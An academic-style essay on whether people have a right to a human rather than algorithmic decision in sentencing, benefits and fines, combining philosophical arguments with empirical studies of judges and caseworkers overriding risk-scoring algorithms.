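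Susienka's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect simply as a person.
2. When a decision could change the course of someone's life, respecting her requires a moral agent to take responsibility for it, aware of what it will mean for her in particular.
3. A machine cannot take responsibility in this way.
4. So if a machine decides and nobody takes responsibility for the decision, she has not received the respect she is entitled to, even if the decision is correct.

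Susienka calls taking responsibility in this sense "bearing the moral weight". It differs from finding somebody to blame for a mistake, because the weight exists even when nobody has made a mistake. She accepts that AI systems are agents in a thin sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But they lack self-consciousness, emotions and the vulnerability that lets one person feel compassion for another. She adds that even a machine that could bear the weight would lack the particular obligations that a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient.

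The second step most needs defending, because it isn't obvious why a correct decision should weigh on anybody. Susienka answers that something is wrong with a person who can decide another person's fate and feel nothing. A doctor who correctly tells a patient that she is dying and then leaves the room whistling has made no medical error, but he has treated her badly. However, the example more clearly supports having a human deliver the news than having a human make the diagnosis.

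Susienka thinks a person must endorse a machine's conclusion as her own, not just report it. Suppose a machine proposes a sentence, and a judge reads the whole file, hears the defendant, concludes that the machine is right and passes the sentence. The judge seems to take responsibility for the sentence, even though the machine reached it first. If so, the argument supports a right to have a person answer for the decision, and a machine can still give that person a good deal of help. But the person must have been free to reject the machine's conclusion, since it makes little sense to take responsibility for something one could not have changed. The sympathetic listener Coglianese proposes would therefore not be enough if he had no power to reopen the case.

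Existing law is already a problem for this condition. In England and Wales, a judge must give a life sentence to any adult convicted of murder and chooses only the minimum term, so nobody in the courtroom decides whether to impose the life sentence. Perhaps Parliament bears the weight of that decision, on behalf of defendants it will never meet. But then Parliament could also bear the weight of decisions that software makes under its rules. To reject that conclusion, Susienka would have to say that the mandatory sentence is itself a failure of respect, which is a possible but more radical view.

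Susienka limits her claim to high-stakes decisions, and suggests that the decisions needing protection probably concern liberty, health and relationships. A life sentence clearly qualifies and a parking fine normally doesn't, but the refusal of a disability benefit is harder to place, because one claimant might lose her home over it while another is barely affected. Even a £70 fine could use up somebody's food money for a week. Susienka leaves the boundary to public deliberation, but any boundary based on the type of decision will put some people's cases on the wrong side.

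She also argues that handing decisions over to machines diminishes the people who do it. A judge who has to sentence a real defendant has reason to ask whether the law is just, and may protest or resign if she thinks it isn't. Susienka extends the point to citizens through the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people develop by helping to form the values they live under, and that democracy decays when they no longer feel responsible for it. The argument is partly a prediction that people will lose moral capacities they stop using, which only evidence gathered over time could settle. It is also a claim that delegating grave decisions is beneath human dignity even if those capacities survive. That claim seems too strong as it stands, since most citizens already leave sentencing to judges without degrading themselves.

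### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wrote about weapons that choose their own targets, but their argument also applies to officials. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they first argue, much as McDowell might, that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, so machines cannot replicate it. They then argue that even if a machine's decisions matched a good person's, something would still be wrong with the machine's.

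Three philosophers imagine a soldier who enlists because he wants to kill people of a particular race, but who only kills legitimate targets. Most people would still object to sending him to war. The philosophers think people would also object to sending a soldier who is unmoved by the harm he does. A machine resembles the unmoved soldier because it cannot act for moral reasons. Its decisions are therefore morally deficient in at least one respect, even when they are the right ones.

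The benefits office could employ similar people. Suppose an official hates immigrants and enjoys refusing their claims, but refuses only those the law requires him to. An immigrant who found out would have a legitimate complaint. It is much less clear that she would have one against an official who feels nothing and refuses her because the rules require it, since that is close to Weber's ideal. The hateful official treats her with contempt, which a machine does not. So his case shows that acting for bad reasons can wrong someone, but not that acting for no reasons does. People may also be uneasy about the unmoved soldier because they suspect he will eventually kill someone he shouldn't, which the imagined machine never does.

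The argument is stronger when a decision is supposed to express a moral judgement. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that punishment differs from a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, because it expresses condemnation. Condemnation, like an apology, seems to require somebody who means it. A machine could confine a murderer for the right number of years, but it is doubtful whether it could condemn him. Most benefit refusals only state that the claimant's circumstances don't meet the conditions, so they are closer to the blood test, but a refusal that accuses her of lying also condemns her.

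### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the argument that people catch errors machines miss to "wear thin" as technology improves. They therefore defend human judgement on the grounds of democratic equality rather than results. They argue that in a democracy, decision-makers should be subject to the same kind of decisions they make, so that they and the people they judge could in some meaningful sense swap places. A juror can recognise that she might have been the defendant, which makes her verdict part of a system in which citizens rule themselves. A machine doesn't face the prospect of prison, so Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

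The role-reversibility argument fits the jury trial, its main example. It also fits a benefits office reasonably well, because a low-paid caseworker may one day need the benefit she administers. It fits parking fines best, since most of the officials who issue them probably drive, yet few people would insist on a human decision about a parking fine. Role-reversibility therefore cannot settle by itself which decisions need a human. It also counts against some decisions that humans already make. An immigration officer who orders a deportation is usually a citizen whom the state cannot deport, so she could swap places with the person she is deporting only in a very loose sense.

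Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve in other ways. Democracies may need it only while humans are judging, just as the rule that judges must not hear their relatives' cases has no use for a judge without relatives. If the purpose of role-reversibility is to stop judges from imposing on others what they would never accept for themselves, careful testing of the machine might achieve that too. The reply fails if citizens value judging one another for its own sake, which seems closer to what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have in mind.

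In their later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that judges can show mercy more easily when they can imagine themselves in the dock, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. On their view, a machine that reduced the same sentences by the same amounts as a merciful judge would still not have shown anyone mercy.

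The American law professor Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, objects that mercy is a poor foundation for any right because it is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. Even so, a defendant could have a right to appear before someone capable of mercy, much as a prisoner can have a right to apply for parole without a right to get it. The argument from mercy hardly applies to parking fines, and it applies to benefits decisions only where the law lets officials waive a rule.

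### Reciprocity among citizens

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) compares diagnosing cancer with sentencing criminals. A patient mostly wants an accurate diagnosis and may not care whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. But he thinks that using a robot judge to sentence people, even one less biased and more consistent than a human, would sacrifice reciprocity among fellow citizens, which he considers central to the rule of law. A human judge lives under the same law as the defendant and has to answer to other citizens for how she applies it. She can also give the defendant reasons that he can follow and dispute, while a machine-learning model may reach its result by a process quite unlike human reasoning.

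Tasioulas's concern would remain even if a machine printed the same reasons as a good judge. He is troubled by a world in which the immediate decision about a person's moral standing comes from something that has no share in human solidarity and cannot be accountable as a judge can. This gives him a principled way to separate the three cases. A life sentence affects the defendant's standing among his fellow citizens, and a parking fine doesn't. A benefit refusal affects the claimant's standing if it rests on a finding about what she could reasonably do for herself, but not if it rests on a calculation of income.

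Tasioulas also questions the idea of a machine that decides just as a good official would. Some decisions involve several values that nobody can rank on one scale, so two good judges might set minimum terms of 15 and 18 years for the same murder without either being wrong. He criticises Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein for treating bail as essentially a prediction and neglecting, for instance, the effect of detention on the accused's dependants. Some of the variation between judges that they call noise may be reasonable. When several answers are acceptable, a machine has to pick one, and Tasioulas sees a reason to leave that choice to a person. He grants that the need to treat like cases alike counts against this, and that there may be no best balance between the two considerations.

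His essay does not propose a specific right, but Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of him, gives a "right to a human decision" as an example of the new human rights he is developing. Such a right could vary with the type of decision. A state could forbid machines to pass life sentences, let benefit claimants appeal to a person, and offer neither protection for parking fines.

### Doubts about the right

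Susienka cites Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but Huq's article rejects the general case for one. Huq points out that people are already involved in every machine decision, because they choose the data, set the goal and test the results. He argues that supporters of the right want a person to step in after the machine has classified someone, and that they need to explain why the timing matters. Susienka answers that the engineer who built the system had no particular claimant in mind, and that only someone who considers the individual claimant can recognise her. The two sides probably differ mainly on whether this answer succeeds.

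Huq is also sceptical that a human decision respects people more. Mass systems such as welfare offices and criminal courts often process people quickly, and a powerful stranger may examine their failings and come to dislike them. Someone who claims a disability benefit may have to describe how she washes and uses the toilet, and may well prefer to tell a machine. A human decision could take away some of her dignity, while a driver with a parking ticket has little dignity at stake either way. But the procedure for a murderer is arguably meant to make him stand before a stranger who examines his conduct.

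Another complaint is that machines judge people as members of groups. Susienka says a defendant deserves a judgement about his own case, not a report about people like him. To examine this, Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it is blue because she can see it. If the screen isn't blue, the owner was unlucky, but something has gone wrong with the friend's eyesight. Huq thinks evidence like the owner's is good enough for predictions but more questionable for establishing what someone did.

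The example supports a rule about evidence, not about who decides. A parking camera photographs the actual car, so it is in the friend's position. A model that refuses a claim because similar people often cheat is in the owner's position, and so is a caseworker who refuses it because the claimant reminds him of others who cheated.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk go on to do what it predicts. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a similar claim as a right to fair treatment by a good instrument, not to a correct answer each time. It also argues that individual appeals can increase the total number of errors, for example if wealthy parents are the most likely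 to contest their children's correctly low grades and tired reviewers give in.

The case for a relational loss assumes that the machine and the official decide equally well, so arguments about accuracy matter only when that assumption fails. Suppose that officials would wrongly refuse 500 out of 10,000 disability claims and software would wrongly refuse 200. Insisting on officials would then mean 300 more wrongful refusals, so the recognition that the other claimants received would have to outweigh that harm. Susienka accepts that such trade-offs can sometimes favour the machine.

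The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on what is easy to quantify, which changes the nature of the decision. This is a reason to distrust claims that a machine decides as well as a person. For example, a machine might predict missed payments as well as officials do, while nobody asks whether a claimant can cope. But Solove and Matsumi also observe that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to satisfy a right to a human decision by adding a reviewer.

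Huq and his opponents disagree less about the life sentence than they seem to. He considers machine decisions feasible where there are many cases and plenty of past data, which excludes many matters that now go to trial. He also accepts that machines may be unsuited to decisions whose main function is to allocate blame. He objects to a general right to a human decision, which would also cover benefit claims and bail.

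The Hungarian philosopher Zsolt Kapelner goes further in defending decisions by machine, though he does not defend them completely. In *Why not Rule by Algorithms?*, published in Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he imagines algorithms that make every political decision without supervision and produce better results than people would. He argues that rule by algorithms avoids the usual objection to government by experts, that it places some people above others, because algorithms are not persons and have no will to impose. By the same reasoning, when a machine decides a claim, the claimant is not at the mercy of an official who could refuse her out of spite.

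Kapelner nevertheless rejects rule by algorithms because he thinks it takes away people's freedom. He imagines a scientist who implants a chip in his brain that makes his career choices at random. She doesn't control him, and neither does anyone else, but he is less free because what he wants no longer affects his career. Citizens whose views make no difference to the laws would be in the same position. This objection is strong against machines that make the rules but weak against machines that apply them. If an elected council sets the parking rules and can change them, enforcing them with a camera doesn't make drivers' votes less effective. The objection is more serious when a model learns a standard for refusing benefits that no elected body chose.

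The law in 2026 protects human involvement mainly by giving people a reviewer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a government can often automate decisions about a benefit by passing a law. People can obtain human intervention in some of these cases, but, as Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes, there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of that review. The United Kingdom loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there may now generally automate significant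 decisions if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many disability claims involve. The GDPR does not apply to the prosecution and punishment of crime, for which the EU has separate rules.

### The tired official

All the arguments for a human decision describe officials at their best. An official who stamps ninety refusals in an hour without opening the files gives the claimants no recognition. He doesn't bear the weight of his decisions in Susienka's sense, and his reasons have more to do with finishing work than with the claimants. If software replaces him, the claimants lose no recognition.

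Susienka would agree that the official fails the claimants, and she doubts that asking someone like him to supervise a machine would help. She quotes a warning by the legal scholar Karen Yeung that such supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for systems they only partly control. Susienka could add that the official at least had a duty to consider each claimant, so they can justifiably complain that he didn't. But a claimant gains little from a duty that officials routinely ignore. Being ignored by a person may even be worse for her, because it can be insulting in a way that dealing with a vending machine is not.

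A better reply is that governments could hire more officials, but that turns the argument for a human decision into an argument for a properly staffed one. Without the extra staff, the relational loss from automation can't exceed the recognition people get now. That recognition is close to nothing for parking fines, depends on the office and the caseworker for benefit claims, and is probably greatest for life sentences, since a murder defendant normally gets a public hearing before a judge who knows his case in detail.

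### If people stopped minding

Huq suggests that the wish for a human decision may fade, and that what seems dehumanising today may seem ordinary to the next generation. If that happened, either the loss would disappear along with the wish, or people would still be losing something without noticing.

On an attitude-dependent view, a human decision is valuable because people care about having one. Just as keeping a hat on indoors insults the host only where people take it as an insult, a machine's refusal of a claim would slight the claimant only as long as she or others regarded it as a slight. An uncomfortable consequence is that a government could eliminate the loss by getting everyone used to machines.

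On an attitude-independent view, the state owes some people a human decision whatever anybody feels about it. Tasioulas's discussion of dignity lends this some support. The robot narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* wonders whether a person's special worth comes from other people's love. Tasioulas objects that such worth could not belong equally to everyone, because some people are unloved. If human worth doesn't depend on attitudes, perhaps the treatment it calls for doesn't either.

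That last step is open to doubt. The ancient Greek historian Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, and asked some Indians, who customarily did so, what would persuade them to burn theirs. Both groups were horrified. They agreed that they owed the dead respect but disagreed about how to show it. Similarly, human dignity could exist whatever people's attitudes are, even if the ways of respecting it depend on custom. One society might then show respect through a hearing before a judge and another through a carefully tested machine. Susienka therefore has to show that a human decision is more than a customary way of showing respect. Her best argument is that no custom could make a machine understand what it is like to go to prison.

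Adaptive preferences are a useful test of these views. The political theorist Jon Elster used the term in *Sour Grapes* (1983) for wants that people unconsciously adjust to what they can get, as the fox does when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Tasioulas argues against treating preferences as the final measure of value, partly because people can adapt them to oppressive circumstances.

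Two hypothetical women, Anna and Beth, are both content for a machine to decide their disability claims. Anna has dealt for years with officials who never listened, and she no longer expects anyone to. Beth has experienced good officials and a good machine, can freely choose either, and picks the machine because she would rather not discuss her bowel problems with a stranger. The simple attitude-dependent view implies that neither has lost anything, because neither minds. That seems right about Beth but wrong about Anna, who stopped minding only because officials neglected her. Defenders of the view can repair it by counting only the attitudes people would have if they knew the alternatives and could choose freely.

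The attitude-independent view explains Anna's loss easily but has more difficulty with Beth, who doesn't seem to have been wronged. Its defenders can say that she has waived a right, as American defendants can waive a jury trial. Susienka likewise would let people have AI judges if they wanted them, but a waiver only makes sense for somebody who has a choice.

A harder case is a society that tried both human and machine judges, abolished the human ones with everybody's informed agreement, and doesn't miss them. Several generations later, a man there is imprisoned for life, and no person has ever considered whether he should be. On the repaired attitude-dependent view, he has lost nothing, provided he too would be content if he knew the alternative. On the attitude-independent view, the state still owes him something. Defenders of that view might compare him to a slave, whose contentment doesn't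 make slavery acceptable. The comparison gives them less support than it appears to, because a slave has also lost his freedom to another person, which is a grave harm whether or not anyone recognises him, while the prisoner would have lost his freedom under a human judge too.

Adaptation can also explain why people want human judges, since most have never known any other kind. And some people may prefer machines because officials have discriminated against them. Their preference comes from injustice, as Anna's does, but it could be a sensible choice among the options they actually have. Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which just over half of Europeans favoured replacing some of their national legislators with AI, and thinks it should prompt reflection on how mistrust grew so deep. Researchers can use surveys to find out what people prefer, but they also need to know what alternatives those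 people have experienced and whether they believe a good human decision is available. On the repaired attitude-dependent view, that evidence could show that a particular group has lost nothing. Defenders of the attitude-independent view have to rely on arguments about cases like the prisoner's, because on their view evidence about preferences can't show whether something has been lost.

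## Court and agency records of officials overriding algorithms

Many courts and agencies record what the software recommended, what the official did and what happened afterwards. Researchers can use these records to check, across thousands of cases, whether officials who override an algorithm are right more often than the algorithm. The records are evidence only about outcome loss, since they can't show whether the state owed the defendant a decision by a human judge.

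### Recorded facts, unrecorded facts and noise

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, uses a simple model of how human and machine predictions differ. Y is the outcome to predict, such as whether a defendant will miss his court date. The algorithm predicts Y from X, the recorded facts, which might include his age, charges and previous convictions. A judge can use X too, and may also notice private information, U, such as the defendant's gang tattoo or signs of remorse. Noise, ε, also affects her prediction. It includes her tiredness and anything about the defendant that catches her attention but reveals little about Y. The algorithm's prediction is therefore f(X), and the judge's is g(X, U, ε).

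The algorithm uses f to turn facts into a prediction and the judge uses g, and these can also differ. A judge who overestimates how much being on parole matters will predict badly even when rested and undistracted. So human judgement makes predictions more accurate only if U improves them more than noise and any mistakes in weighing X worsen them. In the hospital example, the caseworker who rings the claimant's sister gains a very useful U, while a colleague who skips the call and goes by whether he recognises the claimant's name adds only noise.

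Officials can't tell whether a factor is U or noise by how important it feels. Remorse is U if remorseful defendants are less likely to reoffend; otherwise it is noise. Few judges would admit to some of the noise that researchers have found. For example, Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan (2018) found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly.

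### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a decisive U in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula predicts that a certain professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Its designers did nothing wrong in leaving out broken legs, which are too rare to include.

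Meehl's book is better known, though, for its review of about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. In nearly all of them, the formulas did at least as well. In 1986 he remarked that no other controversy in social science had produced so many varied studies with such uniform results (cited in Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*). A later review of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues (2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, although clinicians often did equally well and occasionally did much better.

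These results are compatible with the broken-leg case because people who are free to depart from a formula tend to find too many exceptions. Suppose a caseworker overrides the software forty times, ten times because of something like a hospital stay and thirty times merely because a claimant's story sounded unusual. If the software was right about the thirty, the caseworker has corrected ten decisions and made thirty worse. Defenders of human judgement therefore need to show both that exceptions exist and that officials recognise them reliably.

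Jon Kleinberg and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a machine-learning model to predict which defendants in New York City would break the terms of their release, mainly by failing to appear in court, and simulated what would have happened if judges had followed it. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, the simulations suggested that the city could have reduced such failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest.

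Kleinberg and colleagues then trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. This model captures how judges usually respond to the recorded facts. It leaves out U and most of the noise, such as the effect of a judge's bad mood, because neither is in the data. Following the model's predictions would have led to better results than the judges' actual decisions did. The judges seem to have lost more to noise than they gained from U, which supports Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's argument against discretion.

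Later work narrows the argument for replacing judges. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where judges made such mistakes improved outcomes. Letting it decide every case could be better or worse, depending on the relative weight given to avoiding misconduct and keeping people out of jail.

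The quality of the algorithm matters too. Kleinberg and colleagues built theirs for research, whereas most courts use simpler points-based scores. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that one of these, the Public Safety Assessment, misclassified defendants more often than judges working alone did and recommended cash bail unnecessarily often.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Court records show how defendants behaved after a judge released them, but not how detained defendants would have behaved if released, because someone in jail can't miss a court date. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. It affects every attempt to find out whether an algorithm would have chosen better, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained.

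Researchers who want to find out whether judges learn anything from unrecorded facts cannot assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. Suppose two men of 24 have the same charges and the same criminal record, and the judge detains only the one who has threatened a witness, a fact missing from the data. Assuming that he would have behaved like the other man would mean assuming that the threat was irrelevant.

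A judge may also detain someone for reasons other than risk, such as to punish him, so detaining a low-risk defendant doesn't necessarily mean the judge predicted the risk wrongly. Bail studies reduce this problem by using data from places where the law tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

Judges also differ in how many people they are willing to release. A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct than a strict one, even if she is just as good at telling risky defendants from safe ones. A fair comparison has to separate her skill from her leniency.

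### Bail judges in one American city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) dealt with all three problems in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (*Review of Economic Studies*). They studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges saw an algorithm's scores and recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. The data in their 2023 working paper cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges could override the algorithm for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

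The method relies first on how the court assigns judges. The court never closes, and judges rotate through its shifts, so a defendant's judge depends on when he arrives rather than on what he is like. This is called quasi-random assignment because it isn't strictly random but has much the same effect. Within the same kind of shift in the same period, every judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

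An invented example shows how this helps fill in the missing outcomes. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800, of whom 144 offend, meaning they miss a court date or the police arrest them again. If the algorithm had also released 800, it would have chosen those with the lowest risk scores. The judge released most of these people too, but she detained some, and nobody knows whether they would have offended.

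Other judges have dealt with similar defendants, and some released more of those with low scores. Suppose that among judges who released 80% of the low-score group, 14.7% of the people released went on to offend, and that among judges who released 90%, 15.1% did. Extrapolating in a straight line to a judge who releases the whole group gives an estimate of 15.5%, which is 124 people out of 800.

The last step is to compare the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate. Both release 800 people, so leniency can't explain the difference between 144 and 124. The judge's disagreements with the algorithm about who was risky added 20 offenders, or 2.5 percentage points. If she had instead agreed with the algorithm about risk but been more cautious than its designers, releasing only the 700 people with the lowest scores, the researchers would have compared her with an algorithm that also released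 700 and found no difference in skill.

The published article reports that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Most judges made overrides no better than random ones. In the working paper, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, about 15% of its usual level, and nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants by lottery. The 70% figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to almost all of the judges. The 90% figure is more precise, with a standard error of about 6 points.

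The working paper's averages show no sign that the judges as a group detained the riskier defendants. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released offended. By extrapolation, 14.7% of all defendants would have offended if the judges had released everyone. For every 1,000 defendants, that means about 132 offenders among the 830 released, and about 147 if the judges had released all 1,000. Detaining the other 170 therefore prevented only about 15 of them from offending. That is roughly 9%, a lower rate than among those released, though the margin of error is wide enough for the true rate to be anywhere between almost zero and about a fifth.

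The extrapolation is the most doubtful step, since no judge released everyone. But it is fairly short, because many judges released nearly all the defendants with low scores. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and allowed for the best and worst behaviour from the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence. Luck alone does not explain the weaker judges' results, because a judge whose earlier cases suggested she would do one point worse than another judge did about 0.7 points worse on average in her later ones.

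### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best six, so the researchers compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the others. This second, better group includes some judges who were probably only about as good as the algorithm. The better group overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker group. Years of experience, political party, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor made no clear difference to which group a judge was in. The only background that did was police work. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

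The difference seems to come from how the judges used information that the algorithm didn't have. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers trained models to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. The better judges did better than the models of their own decisions, so unrecorded information helped them more than inconsistency hurt them. The weaker judges did worse than their models, so they would have improved by sticking to their own habits and ignoring whatever else they noticed.

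The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings in the file that did predict misconduct, such as evidence that the defendant was a threat to someone. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that their release rate also fell after they heard the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a violent felony while on release. It dropped by as much as about 12 percentage points over their next few work periods, while the better judges' rate didn't fall.

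When the researchers surveyed the judges, the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors, including race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The better judges also ordered treatment or counselling more often, and cash bail less often. Sending an addicted defendant to treatment may reduce the defendant's risk, so part of what the study measures as skill at prediction could be the benefit of responding to people's needs. If so, a more accurate algorithm that only released or detained people would not replace everything these judges did.

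The judges in the study also had few opportunities to learn anything in person. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Their U consisted mostly of written notes, for instance that the defendant was homeless or had no telephone number. None of them did anything like ringing the claimant's sister. The study is therefore good evidence about what human judgement adds in a hurried court, but weaker evidence about what it could add if judges had time to ask questions.

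Overrides also don't capture every disagreement. Albright (2025) finds that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and interprets this as evidence that following a recommendation can protect a judge from blame. Some judges may therefore have followed the algorithm when their own judgement was better.

### Cases that look identical to the algorithm

Comparing an official's accuracy with an algorithm's cannot show whether the official knows anything useful. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) explain why with a small model in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. Suppose a patient's true risk is the sum of a recorded part, X, a hidden part, U, and chance. The algorithm measures X exactly but has no access to U. The doctor can tell only whether X and U are each above or below average, and she also makes random errors. If X is 8 points above average and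 U is 1 point above, the true risk is 9 points above average, leaving chance aside. The algorithm's estimate of 8 is close, while the doctor's judgement that both are high is far less precise. She predicts less accurately than the algorithm, but she knows something about U, which no algorithm could learn from the recorded data.

The test checks whether experts can tell apart cases that are identical in the data. For example, a caseworker might review a hundred pairs of benefit claimants. The two people in each pair have the same file, but one is in hospital and the other has moved abroad. In every pair, the caseworker extends one person's deadline and suspends the other's payments, and in 70 pairs he correctly gives the extension to the person in hospital. Researchers then toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap his two decisions, and repeat this shuffling thousands of times.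 The shuffled decisions will be right in about 50 pairs on average, and almost never in as many as 70. So the caseworker must have used information that wasn't in the files, even if he couldn't say what it was. If he had been right in only 52 pairs, there would be no good evidence that he had used any such information.

Few real cases are exactly alike, so researchers usually have to pair similar ones. This makes the test less certain, because the expert may be responding to a small difference in the recorded facts.

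They applied the test to emergency-room doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut. Hospitals can assess these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, calculated from nine recorded facts. The doctors passed the test, although the score was arguably more accurate than they were. Alur and colleagues' 2024 paper, which uses data on 3,617 patients, sorted a sample of 2,893 into 669 groups whose members were identical on all nine facts. Within these groups, the doctors' decisions still helped, on average, to distinguish patients who later suffered serious harm from those who did not. But most groups contained only a handful of patients, so the researchers couldn't use them to tell which kinds of patient most needed a doctor's opinion.

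*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) addresses that difficulty by grouping cases that no algorithm in a given class can usefully tell apart, even if the recorded facts differ slightly. The researchers tested this on chest X-rays of patients who might have a collapsed lung. The doctors were no better than the algorithms on average, but for nearly 30% of patients, whom the researchers could identify in advance, the doctors' opinions improved the predictions. A hospital would lose this benefit if it relied only on doctors or only on an algorithm, whichever was more accurate overall.

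These tests support keeping people who examine the case, but don't show that those people should make the final decision. A hospital could enter the doctor's opinion into the algorithm as another fact, much as a benefits agency could let a caseworker record a hospital stay. The tests also rely on the assumption that the decision doesn't change the outcome. That is reasonable for a collapsed lung, which is there whatever the doctor decides, but less so for benefits, because suspending a claimant's payments may cause the rent arrears that a researcher later counts.

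*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an experiment in Peru's environmental enforcement agency that randomly varied whether managers or an algorithm gave analysts their lists of cases. Replacing the managers reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, which the researchers link to managers' discretion in matching cases to analysts. The managers may have known things about the analysts or the cases that the algorithm didn't. Giving analysts a suggested completion date had an effect nearly as large, raising the share finished on time by about 4 points.

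### A software fault in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help its child-protection hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. The software gives most reports a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the predicted chances that the authorities will later remove a child from home and that somebody will report the family again. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the software flags the report, and a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

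For a time, a software fault treated some facts about families as zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. Researchers could not ethically have set up such an experiment with real children. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers saw. If workers had just followed the displayed score, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often, whether it was right or wrong.

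Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, but only around 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families mostly confirmed these choices, opening a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others they visited.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a reanalysis that adjusts for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation, confirms that workers noticed many risks that the software had missed. But workers also seem to have investigated wrongly flagged reports more often than similar reports without a flag, and those investigations seem to have led to help for the family less often. This is consistent with automation bias, but there were only 41 wrongly flagged reports, too few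 for a firm conclusion. Even so, the workers weren't just obeying the software, since in the earlier analysis they investigated 57% of the wrongly flagged reports, compared with 66% of all flagged ones.

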